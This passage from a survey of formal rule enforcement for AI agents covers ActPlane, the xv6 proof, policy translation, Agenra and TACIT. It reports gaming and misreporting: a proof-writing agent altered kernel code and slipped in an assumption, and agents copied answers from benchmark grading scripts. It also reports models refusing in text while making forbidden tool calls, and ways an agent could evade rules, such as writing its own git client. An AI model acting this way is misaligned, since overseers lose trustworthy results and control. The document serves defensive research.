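The first line attaches the label AGENT to the coding agent's process. A compiler translates the rule into a compact table, and an eBPF program in the kernel consults that table whenever a process starts a program, uses a file, opens a connection or exits. The engine then works through a session like this:

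1. The agent edits `app.js`. The engine records the change, so earlier test results no longer count.
2. The agent runs a script that contains `git commit`. The new process has inherited the AGENT label and no test has passed since the edit, so the engine kills it.
3. The agent receives the explanation in the rule's last line and runs `npm test`.
4. The tests finish with exit code 0, which means success. The engine records this, and the next commit goes ahead.

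A check on tool calls could miss step 2, because the agent's tool call contains only the script's name. The kernel detects `git` starting whether the agent calls it directly or through the script.

A rule can have one of three effects. `block` prevents an operation, `kill` ends the process just after the operation, and `notify` only sends the agent a message. `block` is safer for file deletion, because `kill` would act after the file was gone.

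To enforce rules about data, ActPlane carries labels between processes and files. If L(x) is the set of labels on x, the main updates are:

- Process p reads file f: L(p) becomes L(p) ∪ L(f).
- Process p writes file f: L(f) becomes L(f) ∪ L(p).
- Process p starts process c: L(c) includes L(p).

Suppose the file `.env`, which often holds passwords, has the label SECRET. A process that reads the file gains that label. If the process writes a copy to `notes.txt`, the copy gains the label too, and so does any other process that reads the copy. A rule can then stop any process with the label from opening a network connection.

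Labels apply to whole processes and files, so this rule also stops a program that has read `.env` from sending even harmless data. Labels never disappear on their own, so more and more objects can become restricted during a long session.

### Rules an agent can tighten but not loosen

ActPlane lets an agent add rules while it works, since the agent often knows details such as which test command a project uses. Each group of processes belongs to a domain D, which inherits the rules of its parent domain:

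rules(D) = rules(parent(D)) ∪ local(D)

A checker in the kernel rejects any attempt to change or remove an inherited rule. It also rejects any added rule that would let the agent satisfy an `unless` exception without meeting the condition behind it. For example, suppose the user's rule forbids a commit unless a certain label is present. If an added rule let the agent create that label, the agent could commit without meeting the condition the label represents. If every rule were a plain prohibition, this second check would be unnecessary, because adding a rule could only reduce what the agent may do.

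Rules loaded before the agent starts still apply if an attacker controls the agent. Rules the agent writes for itself help it avoid mistakes, but they don't protect against a hostile agent, which could write none.

Zheng and colleagues place the compiler outside the trusted computing base, arguing that its bugs could weaken only the agent's own rules. But the compiler also translates the user's rules, and if it translates one incorrectly, the kernel will enforce the wrong rule.

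### How well ActPlane works

To test the engine, Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from real projects and created five recorded runs for each. Two of the five followed the rule, and the other three broke it directly, through a script, or through a file that looked harmless. A model then continued each run for up to five steps, and the same model, acting as judge, decided whether the agent had ended up complying. The results with Qwen3.6 27B were:

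| System | Violations the agent corrected (of 114) | Compliant runs handled correctly (of 76) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model judges each tool call | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Text patterns applied to tool calls | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

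ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 2.3 times as many violations as the three other systems, and 3.2 times as many as its own engine without explanations. Most of its advantage over the other systems came from indirect violations. Those systems caught almost none of the indirect violations hidden in harmless-looking files.

The explanations barely changed the share of violations the engine detected, which was 77.2% with them and 75.4% without. But the agent complied after 97.7% of detections when it received an explanation, and after only 31.4% when it received a bare refusal. Explanations therefore help an agent finish its work within the rules, but whether the kernel detects a hostile action depends on the rules themselves.

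The full system also mishandled 18 compliant runs, compared with one for the version without explanations. Zheng and colleagues attribute 17 of the 18 to rules that were too broad. If both versions used the same rules, that can't fully account for the difference, and the explanations may have led the agent to abandon acceptable work.

The researchers showed the rule-writing model which violations it had missed. The model revised the rules once, and detection rose to 94.7%. The revised rules were tested on the same runs that prompted the revisions, so this figure doesn't show how well they would detect other violations.

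A second test used OpenAgentSafety, a set of 361 office and personal-assistant tasks that ask an agent to do something with an unsafe effect, such as copying credentials. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped the unsafe behavior in 78 of these, or 74%. In the other 28, the harm was in a message, in the contents of a file, or inside a service such as a database, where ActPlane couldn't observe it. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without it.

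In this test, GPT-5.5 wrote each task's rules from the task description before the agent started. The description often named the dangerous file or command, which made a suitable rule easier to write. The 74% figure may therefore not apply to prompt injection, where the harmful instruction appears only after the agent has started.

ActPlane was also tested on 21 of the 217 coding tasks in a benchmark, chosen because they included rules the kernel could enforce. Scores for meeting the user's requests rose by 9.9 points, and scores for following rules rose by 2.8 points.

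The engine slowed a replay of an agent's actions by 1.9% with 32 active rules. Compiling the Linux kernel, which uses files and processes much more heavily, took 6.5% longer with 32 rules and up to 8.4% longer with 100. None of the rules fired during these measurements, so the results don't include the time an agent spends recovering from a refusal.

Because rules name programs, an agent can avoid a rule about `git commit` by writing its own Git client, although the engine still detects the client's file writes and network connections. Similarly, the rule about tests establishes that `npm test` succeeded but not that the tests checked anything useful. ActPlane doesn't inspect file contents. It also assumes that nobody has compromised the kernel or gained the right to load other eBPF programs.

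### Proofs about the kernel itself

Sandlock and ActPlane both depend on the Linux kernel working correctly. If a bug lets a program change the kernel's memory, the program can switch off every rule described above. Tests and years of use are evidence that such bugs are rare in the parts people rely on most, but only a proof can rule them out. Researchers have proved strong properties of much smaller kernels.

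The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which means that it leaves file systems and most device drivers to ordinary processes. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C behave as a formal specification requires. The proof rules out whole classes of bugs in the verified code, including memory errors and crashes. Later proofs covered the compiled program on some processors. They also showed that, in a suitable configuration, a process can't change or read another's data without a capability that permits it. All these proofs assume that the hardware works correctly, and they don't rule out leaks through timing.

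In October 2026, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, reported a proof about xv6, a small teaching system that works much more like Linux. It has processes, a file system and ordinary Unix system calls, and it runs on several processor cores at once. Their proof covers the exact bytes of the compiled kernel on a detailed model of a RISC-V processor, so they don't have to trust the C compiler. It establishes several properties:

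- No program can corrupt the kernel's memory or enter the kernel except through its official entry point.
- The file system stays consistent even if the power fails during an operation.
- If a user types `echo hello world`, the system prints that text, reports one of the permitted errors or prints nothing.
- An unverified program running in xv6's own sandbox can't change any file, except through files that were already open when it started.

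The last property holds whatever the program does, which is the kind of guarantee an agent's sandbox needs. The proof doesn't establish that secrets can't leak from one process to another, or that every process will eventually make progress. It depends on the accuracy of the hardware model and the correctness of Rocq, the program that checked the proof.

The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel. AI agents wrote most of the proof, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall approach and many of the intermediate specifications. When an agent couldn't prove a claim about creating files, it once changed the kernel's code to make the proof easier, and another time added the claim as an assumption. An automatic report of every assumption behind the final theorem revealed the added assumption. The proof had failed because another part of the kernel contained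 a bug.

These proofs don't carry over to Linux, because each is about particular code. The xv6 sandbox and the Linux feature are both called seccomp, but a theorem about one doesn't apply to the other. Linux also runs its file systems, drivers, Landlock and eBPF in the same privileged memory, so a bug in a driver could undermine a correct implementation of Landlock. A proof would have to cover all the code loaded on a machine, or show that any code it leaves out can't interfere.

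Linux's size also makes it hard to verify. The xv6 proof has about 1.6 million lines for 6,657 lines of kernel code, or about 240 lines of proof per line of code. At that ratio, a proof covering ten million lines of Linux would need 2.4 billion lines. The proof's length matters less than it did in 2009, because agents can now write proofs, and the xv6 project took only 102 days. But someone would still have to state exactly what Linux should do, and update the specification and proof as the kernel changes.

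A more practical option is to run Linux inside a virtual machine on top of a small verified kernel or hypervisor (the software that separates virtual machines). The boundary around the virtual machine could then hold even if an agent took over Linux. Linux would still have to enforce finer rules, such as one that protects `notes.txt` from a program in the same virtual machine.

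## Who writes the rules, and how do they go wrong?

A kernel can enforce a rule without fail, and a solver can prove that a plan obeys it, but the rule itself may be wrong. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Someone asks for a program that sorts a list. The specification requires the output to be in increasing order, and a verifier proves that the program meets this specification. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list would also pass, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

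Rules for agents can fail in the same way, as when the specification for the deletion task didn't mention `notes.txt`. A proof that an action follows the policy shows that the action is safe only if the policy is right.

### What projects ask of their agents

Many software projects already have rules for coding agents, written as prose in files called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Before building ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues studied these files in 64 popular projects, as they stood on 23 May 2026. A language model divided the files into 2,116 statements and labelled each one, and people checked a sample of 100. Of the statements, 64% were policies, which require, forbid or put a condition on something the agent does. The rest described the project.

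Of the 1,361 policies, 83% concerned something a program could observe:

| What a check has to examine | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning or style | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
| The contents of a file | 38% | "Prefer const over let." |
| One event, such as a command | 29% | "Never push to main directly." |
| Several events, or where data has been | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

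Most of the observable policies couldn't be enforced as written. Only 26.4% named every command and path that a check would need. Another 64.2% relied on knowledge of the project. For example, a checker can't enforce a rule against changing "upstream source code" until someone lists the directories that hold it. The other 9.4% depended on the task, such as a rule against updating dependencies without approval. Policies about several events were the least complete, and 95% of them needed project or task context.

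The sample favoured recent projects about AI agents, so the shares may differ for other projects. But if they are roughly right, a company that wrote one fixed set of rules for all its projects could cover only about a quarter of the observable policies.

### From a sentence to a rule

Take "run the tests before committing" in a project written in Rust. In ActPlane's language, the simplest starting point is a ban on commits by the agent:

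```
kill exec "git" "commit" if AGENT
```

The ban needs an exception for an agent that has run the tests:

```
kill exec "git" "commit" if AGENT
  unless after exec "cargo" "test"
```

This version accepts a test run that failed. Adding `exits 0` requires success, but a successful run in the morning would still cover code the agent wrote in the afternoon. The finished rule therefore cancels old results whenever a Rust file changes:

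```
kill exec "git" "commit" if AGENT
  unless after exec "cargo" "test" exits 0
  since write "**/*.rs"
```

Each addition specifies something the sentence left open, and the author has to know the project to supply the test command and the file pattern. As written, the rule still appears to accept `cargo test` on a single package, although the project requires the whole suite. An old test result also still counts after a configuration file or some test data changes. A stricter rule could close both gaps, but it would interrupt more commits that were fine.

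In the study, 607 policies, about 45% of the total, concern events on which ActPlane can enforce rules. GPT-5.5 translated all 607 into rules that compiled, for about 3 cents per policy, and only two needed a second attempt. Two-thirds of the resulting clauses notify the agent without stopping anything.

A rule that compiles is well formed but may not match the sentence it was translated from. Models cross-checked the translations and people reviewed 100 of them, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how many were wrong. In their enforcement test, which is more informative, the model-written rules missed almost a quarter of the violations, and some were too broad.

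### How often a translation is right

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the whole field. Their main evidence is that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language had the right meaning. That range comes from just two results in one study, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4o scored 24.8% without any examples, and Gemma 2 27B scored 34.2% after training on the task.

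The models had to describe puzzles in PDDL, a language that planning programs read. The three kinds of puzzle involved a robot hand stacking blocks, a robot carrying balls between rooms, and robots painting tiles. Of GPT-4o's descriptions, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% had a solution, but most described a different puzzle from the one in the text, so a planner would have solved the wrong puzzle. Many errors came from models adding object types that the puzzle's definition didn't include.

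GPT-4o and Gemma 2 are 2024 models, so those figures are a poor guide to current models. Newer studies differ on how much has improved. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo and Chrpa, 2026) tested six models on goals that video game testers had written in informal language. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) had models write specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave over time, and ran each one through a model checker. *RAISE* (Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) tested access rules in Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services for deciding who may do what.

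| Study | What the model wrote | Model | Valid form | Right meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | Puzzles in PDDL | GPT-4o | 96.1% | 24.8% |
| Balyo and Chrpa | Game-testing goals in PDDL | Six models | Not given | Over 92% |
| Bisharat and colleagues | TLA+ specifications | The strongest tested | Not given | 16% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Cedar policies | GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% |
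| Zhou and colleagues | Cedar policies | Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.7% |

The difference probably depends more on the task than on the model. A tester's goal for a known game is fairly simple, while an access policy combines several conditions and exceptions. Under one requirement in the Cedar test, finance managers can make payments only in business hours. The invoice must also be approved, except when the manager is on the company's network. Let h mean business hours, a an approved invoice and n the company's network. For a finance manager, the requirement is:

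h ∧ (a ∨ n)

A model can easily write the exception as a separate rule, which gives:

(h ∧ a) ∨ n

The second policy is valid Cedar and looks reasonable, but it lets a manager in the office issue payments at midnight.

The grading also affects these numbers. In the Cedar test, each model had one attempt and no feedback, and a policy counted as correct only if it passed every check for its scenario. On average, both models' policies passed more than 70% of the checks. In the TLA+ test, the best score rose from 16% to 26% when the model received the names that the checker expected, so some failures were due to naming. Training also helps. After practice on about 5,400 verified scenarios, a model with only 9 billion parameters wrote correct Cedar policies 46.9% of the time, although its test scenarios came from the same templates as its training data.

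### Catching a bad translation

Amster and colleagues' tool uses two models to check whether a formal translation matches the original requirement. One translates the formal version back into English without access to the requirement, and the other compares the two English texts. They argue that a single model given both the requirement and the formal version would be biased, because a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to interpret the formal version as sorting.

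In one test, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array `a` and return the result `c`. The contract contained this line:

```
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

The first model described the result as every element except the last. The second model rejected the contract because the requirement was about the first element.

For contracts in the language Dafny, this method caught 94.5% of mismatches and accepted 91.7% of faithful translations. Across four formal languages, the average of those two rates was 4 to 6 percentage points higher than for a single model with the same hints. Stronger models may need the method less. In a variant where the second model also saw the formal text, the advantage almost disappeared with the strongest model tested.

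A specification can also repeat the mistake it was meant to catch. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a requirement and a C program that might be wrong, and asked for a specification to check the program against. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong. Some of the wrong programs passed verification because the specification was too weak to expose the bug, or because the model described what the program did instead of what it was required to do. More elaborate prompting didn't fully solve this. An agent that drafts a plan and then writes the rule for judging it could approve its own error in the same way, so deriving the rule from the request before any plan exists is safer.

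*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) has a reviewer, either a person or a model, approve the policy's meaning in small pieces before a model writes the policy. In one example, an album-sharing app lets band members download the tracks. If the system records only that a user has the role "band member", a member of any band can download the album. The rule has to refer to the members of this album's band. The reviewer has to catch this mistake at the start, because every later check uses the same vocabulary and cannot detect it.

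With this process, 178 of 200 policies were equivalent to the reference policy, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) also found that dividing up the work helped. In that study, a model writing policies directly produced a fully correct one for fewer than one input in six, mostly because it often produced no usable policy.

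### People, models and agents as authors

The author of a rule can be a person, a model that works before the task starts, or the agent itself. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a rule language for people, although models can write it too. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
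end
```

Suppose a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The transfer goes ahead if Bob is the user's son, but the user has to confirm it if the agent has picked a colleague called Bob. The rule is easy to read, but the decision is made in `is_to_family_member`, which is ordinary code that someone has to write and keep up to date.

Using this language, the researchers prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions and every traffic violation in their driving scenarios. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 caught 87.26% of risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. For household robots, 95.56% of the actions that o1's rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the hazards, so they were more often too narrow than too broad. Newer models may do better than o1, which dates from 2024.

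A model can also write rules for a single task. In ActPlane's safety test, GPT-5.5 wrote rules for 303 of the 361 tasks from their descriptions alone, and found nothing concrete to restrict in the other 58. Because it hadn't read any web pages or project files, a prompt injection in them couldn't influence the rules. But GPT-5.5 also couldn't account for anything the description left out.

The agent doing the work has more information, including which command runs the tests. In a trial on 21 coding tasks, an agent submitted 110 rule changes while working. But by then, an agent may already have read hostile text.

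Agents can also learn rules from their own failures. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) tested this in simulated environments, including ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments. In some ScienceWorld tasks, the agent has to select the thermometer before the object it is measuring, and the wrong order can end the game. After a failure, a model picks one of six rule types and fills in the details. The system then replays the rule on old logs and accepts it only if it would have intervened in at least 30% of the failed runs and blocked no more than 10% of the useful actions in successful ones.

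The logs need to include successful runs. In an early experiment, the model was given only failed runs, and its rule interfered with 61.4% of successful ones. Replay can't show how a rule will behave in situations that aren't in the logs, and the menu can't express every kind of failure.

When the agent received the thermometer rule and others like it as prose, it still broke them in 70% of episodes, the same share as before. When the system enforced them, violations fell to zero. That result mainly confirms that the enforcement worked, because the same code both blocked and counted violations. The agent's score also rose by about 10 points, which is better evidence that the rules were useful.

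| Author | What the author knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person, in advance | What the organisation wants | Can't foresee every project and task |
| A model, before the task | The user's request | Misses hazards that the request doesn't mention |
| The agent, during the task | The project and what has happened so far | May already be following an attacker's instructions |
| A model, from old logs | Which actions led to failure | Can't learn from events that haven't happened yet |

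### Why an agent should only add restrictions

ActPlane gets some of the benefit of the agent's knowledge by letting it add restrictions but not remove inherited ones. Let A(P) be the set of actions that a list of prohibitions P allows. If the agent adds a second list Q, an action has to satisfy both:

A(P ∪ Q) = A(P) ∩ A(Q)

The result can't contain anything outside A(P). Whatever a hostile agent writes, it can't permit an action that the user has forbidden.

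The agent can still obstruct the work by adding rules. If the user allows commits only after the tests have passed, and the agent adds a ban on running the tests, no commit is possible. A person can notice this and remove the ban. The restriction also doesn't fix a user's rule that was too loose from the start.

The formula covers only simple prohibitions, and rules with exceptions still need ActPlane's extra check. Permissions that an agent can use up cause a subtler problem.

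### When a wider permission blocks a workflow

People also have to revise policies as requirements change. Vatsa and colleagues keep a log that links every approved piece of a policy to a sentence in the requirements. If a sentence changes, a reviewer looks only at the affected pieces, and the system writes and checks a new policy. Cedar evaluates each request separately, so a solver can check whether the new policy permits everything the old one did. If it doesn't, the solver can produce a request that the old policy permits and the new one blocks.

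Comparing single requests isn't enough when permissions run out. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes an agent with a list of two permissions. Permission 1 covers one deletion of object B, and permission 2 covers one deletion of object A. For each deletion, the system uses the first permission on the list that fits and hasn't run out.

Now suppose someone widens permission 1 to cover either object:

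| Sequence | Original permissions | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Allowed | Blocked: A uses permission 1, and nothing is left for B |
| B, then A | Allowed | Allowed |
| A, then A | Blocked | Allowed: A uses permission 1, then permission 2 |

The agent can no longer delete A and then B, which was the purpose of the policy, but it can delete A twice. Checking requests one at a time would miss this, because each deletion is still possible on its own. A test that deleted B first would also miss it.

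A better way of choosing which permission to use wouldn't fully solve the problem. Suppose one permission allows a single deletion of A or B, and another allows a single deletion of A or C. If the agent deletes A first, the system has to use up one of them before the agent's next request arrives. Using the first blocks a later deletion of B, and using the second blocks a later deletion of C.

### Keeping workflows and staying safe are separate goals

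Shivakumar and colleagues check two properties of a revised policy. Let S be the set of action sequences that the old policy allows, S′ the set that the new one allows, and F the set of forbidden sequences. The revision preserves workflows if S ⊆ S′, and the new policy is safe if S′ ∩ F is empty. Four of their test revisions, each checked against six required workflows, show that neither property implies the other:

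| Revision | Workflows kept | Allows a forbidden sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the order of the two original permissions | 6 of 6 | No |
| Add a second permission to delete A | 6 of 6 | Yes |
| Remove the permission to delete A | 1 of 6 | No |
| Widen permission 1 to cover A and B | 4 of 6 | Yes |

To prove preservation for sequences of any length, Agenra uses a simulation. This is a relation R between usage counts under the old policy, u, and usage counts under the new one, v. It has to meet two conditions:

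1. The starting counts are related.
2. Whenever u and v are related and the old policy allows an action that changes u to u′, the new policy also allows it and changes v to some v′ that is related to u′.

By induction, the new policy then allows every sequence that the old one allowed. The widened permission fails the second condition. After the agent deletes A, the old policy still allows B and the new one doesn't, so no suitable relation exists.

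Some revisions, such as raising a quota, adding a permission at the end of the list, or swapping two permissions that never cover the same action, have a simulation by construction. For other revisions with finite quotas, a Python program proposes a relation and Lean checks it, so a wrong proposal can't lead to a false certificate.

The researchers tried the method on 51 revisions they wrote themselves, including all 24 orderings of a list of four permissions. It certified all 21 revisions that preserved workflows, 16 by construction and five through a proposed relation. It certified none of the 30 that lost a workflow, and the researchers confirmed each loss by running the sequence. They don't claim that these revisions are typical or that the method certifies every harmless change.

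A certificate doesn't establish safety. Two of the five revisions that needed a proposed relation broke the separate safety rule. In another test, an agent had to look up an address and send a report there once. Raising the lookup quota let the agent confirm the address. Raising the send quota also preserved every workflow, but it let the agent send the report again if a reviewer approved the second send. To find such problems, Agenra searches for forbidden sequences up to a chosen length. It also reports when a policy is so strict that the search finds no way to complete the task.

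The proofs assume that the agent makes one call at a time and that outside services respond the same way under both policies. They also use Agenra's own rules for using up permissions, which may differ from an application's. For example, Agenra certified a real change to Dyad, an open-source app builder, that raised the free quota from five messages to ten. Dyad returns failed messages to the quota and resets the quota after a set time, but Agenra's model does neither. The certificate therefore covers only successful messages within one quota period.

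## Do formal constraints make agents safer, and at what cost?

A checker that rejects every action prevents all the harm an agent could do, along with all the useful work. A test of formal constraints therefore has to measure safety and task completion in the same runs. Dantas and colleagues combine them in the safe success rate:

safe success rate = (tasks completed correctly and within the rules) / (all tasks)

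If the task is to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, an agent that also deletes `notes.txt` doesn't count as a safe success, and neither does an agent that deletes nothing.

### What a fair comparison needs

To find out whether a formal action language makes an agent safer, researchers would have to change only the format of the actions. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) compares tool interfaces this way. It holds the model, task, starting state, faults and budget constant, so any difference in results comes from the interface.

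Permissions have to match too, which is harder because formal languages usually leave out actions that a shell allows. Suppose an agent with a shell can delete any file, while an agent with a formal language can delete only two. The formal language will look safer, but a sandbox with the same limits might have protected the files just as well. A good experiment would therefore test both formats with and without the checker, inside the same sandbox.

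The researchers would also have to inspect the final state of the machine, because commands can fail without reporting an error. *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that between 23% and 47% of failed Bash commands returned the exit code for success.

No published study seems to meet this standard for system administration. The closest is *ParseGap* (2026), which tested ten models on 19 coding tasks, nine of which contained a hidden attack. The agents always wrote shell commands, and the researchers varied the check on those commands. One check, ShellPlan, supports only part of the shell language and escalates commands that use other features.

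With ShellPlan, none of the 54 attack runs by the six strongest models succeeded. These models also completed all 36 of their ordinary development runs, as they did without a check. The four smaller models completed only 18 of 40 harmless runs with ShellPlan, compared with 33 without a check. The harmless runs included tasks that deliberately asked for unsupported shell features, so this drop is probably larger than it would be in everyday use. The study measures safety and completion together, but it doesn't compare a shell with a different action language.

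### TACIT's safety test

TACIT runs an agent's Scala code only if it compiles. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, its developers tested how well the system's types protect secrets. They gave an agent a sample software project with a directory of API keys and classified documents. They paired each of 12 legitimate tasks, such as summarising a classified incident report, with each of 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user's own request was malicious. Five asked for secrets directly, and six used a pretext, such as an administrator's emergency.

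Each model went through all 131 trials under two conditions. In one, the secrets were in the `Classified` container, whose contents only pure functions can process. In the other, they were ordinary text. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output:

| Model | Secrets | Injection trials without a leak (of 120) | Malicious requests without a leak (of 11) | All trials without a leak | Legitimate tasks done correctly |
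|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Protected | 120 | 11 | 100% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Unprotected | 120 | 9 | 98.5% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Protected | 120 | 11 | 100% | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Unprotected | 117 | 3 | 91.6% | 88.3% |

The container stopped every leak, and neither model completed fewer legitimate tasks with it. Sonnet completed more, but the developers suspect this is an artefact of the set-up. Without the container, Sonnet sometimes ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

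The agents wrote Scala in both conditions, so the test compares protected with unprotected secrets but not a formal language with shell commands or prose. It also counts only leaks, so an agent that deleted the wrong file would still have passed.

Ten of the 13 leaks came from the malicious requests, but 11 such requests is a small sample. If each had an independent 24% chance of causing a leak, there would still be no leaks in all 11 about 5% of the time. The case for TACIT therefore rests mainly on the compiler's rules, which apply to every program, and the trials are evidence that the software follows them.

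The developers also ran TACIT on the standard AgentDojo tasks, and only one of 1,926 injection trials counted as a successful attack. In that trial, the agent booked the hotel the user wanted but quoted reviews in which the attacker had recommended another hotel. The test counted this as a success for the attacker because the other hotel's name appeared in the output.

CaMeL is an earlier system that tracks data while a restricted Python program runs. With o4-mini, it completed 81.4% of the office tasks and TACIT completed 52.9%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two systems' results were close in three areas, and TACIT was far ahead in the fourth, travel. TACIT's developers describe the two systems' completion rates on these tasks as comparable, which is generous for o4-mini. The comparison doesn't include an agent with ordinary tool calls, so we can't tell from it how much either system's restrictions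 lower completion rates.

### The same risky request in prose and in code

An older experiment compared prose with code in the user's request, not in the agent's actions. In *RedCode*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 kinds of risky operation as Python programs, such as one that deletes the system file `/etc/passwd`. They translated most of them into Bash, then described the programs in English, either in a short summary or step by step. They used the resulting 4,050 test cases to test 19 agents inside containers, where scripts checked the outcomes, such as whether the file had been deleted.

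Agents refused less often and carried out the harmful operation more often when the request was in English than when it contained the code. Guo and colleagues looked more closely at an agent based on GPT-4 and found that it refused step-by-step descriptions less often than summaries. They suggest that the agents failed to recognise the risk in a description, and then wrote and ran the dangerous code themselves.

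Every agent acted by running code, whatever the form of the request, so this doesn't show that agents are safer when they act in a formal language. Agents also refused Bash requests less often than Python ones, although both languages have exact grammars.

Another part of the benchmark suggests the opposite. Guo and colleagues asked models to complete malicious programs, giving them the first line of a Python function and a description of what it should do. GPT-4 refused only 13.8% of these requests. Most of the models rarely refused, although they had rejected ordinary-language requests for malware in earlier benchmarks. This is probably because refusals depend on which kinds of request a model saw in safety training. All these models are from 2024 or earlier, so the refusal rates are mainly of historical interest.

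Three studies from 2026 examine a related mismatch between what models write and what they do. *Mind the GAP* describes models that refuse a request in text while making the forbidden tool call. *Before Retrieval Begins* found the same behaviour in open-weight models, where 33.6% of harmful tool calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. *Behavior Beyond Text* compared chat with tool use on 2,304 prompts. In some settings, the mismatch affected 66% of the requests that a model had refused in chat. These studies give a reason to check the tool call itself, since a model can refuse in writing and still act, but they don't repeat RedCode's comparison of prose with code.

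### What typed actions cost

TACIT's developers measured usefulness separately, by comparing typed Scala programs with ordinary tool calls. They used simulated customer-service tasks, with ten runs per task, and SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software faults to repair. In each cell, the first number is for ordinary tool calls and the second is for TACIT:

| Model | Airline tasks completed | Retail tasks completed | Software faults repaired |
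|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% → 45.2% | 53.3% → 57.0% | Not tested |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% → 61.0% | 75.1% → 77.5% | 43.3% → 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% → 58.6% | 74.6% → 75.5% | Not tested |

The customer-service gains range from 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. The developers credit the compiler's error messages and the typed results that tools return. The agents could also combine several tool calls in one program, which may have helped regardless of the types. The loss on software repair is five faults out of 300, too few to establish a real difference.

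The models seldom had trouble writing acceptable code, even though Scala's capability tracking is experimental and rare in training data. On the customer-service tasks, between 0.3% and 7.9% of programs needed a retry, depending on the model and the type of task. Those programs needed 1.1 to 1.4 retries on average.

A study at Microsoft found a much larger cost for a different restriction. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, gave the same models the same office tasks with several interfaces. Some agents could call only typed tools, some could write restricted Python programs that called those tools, and some had only Bash. Their average scores, which include partial credit, were:

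| Interface | Software-company tasks, Opus 4.8 | Software-company tasks, GPT-5.5 | Banking, consulting and law tasks, Opus 4.8 | Banking, consulting and law tasks, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Programs that call typed tools | 52.9% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Bash | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |

Bash also used 19% to 72% fewer tokens than typed tools. The restricted programs scored about the same as direct calls to the same tools, which fits TACIT's results. Bash was far ahead on the software-company tasks, but it also gave agents more permissions. The researchers wrote 60 typed tools for those tasks, covering the operations they expected agents to need, while a shell could reach other functions of the same services. The gap therefore reflects both the format and the difference in what agents could do.

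Mak and colleagues didn't measure safety, but during development they saw agents with a shell copy answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts, or read the files of simulated coworkers instead of contacting them. They blocked both shortcuts before the reported runs. They recommend Bash where a company can isolate arbitrary code, and programs over typed tools where its rules require a fixed list of actions.

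QuoteBench comes closer to isolating the effect of format. Li and colleagues had six models write Bash commands for tasks with awkward quotation marks and filenames, either as plain text or in the command field of a structured tool call. The structured call changed the success rate by between +2.6 and −10.0 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Typed operations avoid the shell's quoting rules, but in a small trial 11 of 36 programs that used them still failed, most often because the model copied the markers around a piece of text as if they were part of it.

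These studies suggest that the notation itself reduces capable models' performance only slightly, and that most of the loss comes from actions the language leaves out. Similarly, constrained decoding seldom harms accuracy when the grammar includes the right answer. A developer can therefore reduce the loss by adding the operations that tasks need, but the checker must then cover those operations too.

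### Why so few blocked agents finished safely

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports the most discouraging figures about enforcement. Its checker blocked up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and within the rules. Dantas and colleagues note that this finding rests on one study and needs replication. They attribute it to agents finding other unsafe routes after a block, but the original results don't support that explanation.

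Sah and colleagues tested two small models on 165 simulated airline and retail tasks, running each task three times. In the baseline, the model's actions ran immediately. In the version with the strictest checks, the same model was also prompted to plan each step and then judge the proposed action against written rules, so the check was not a formal one. After a rejection, the model could try again, up to three attempts.

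| Model and tasks | Completed, no checker | Completed safely, no checker | Completed, with checker | Completed safely, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
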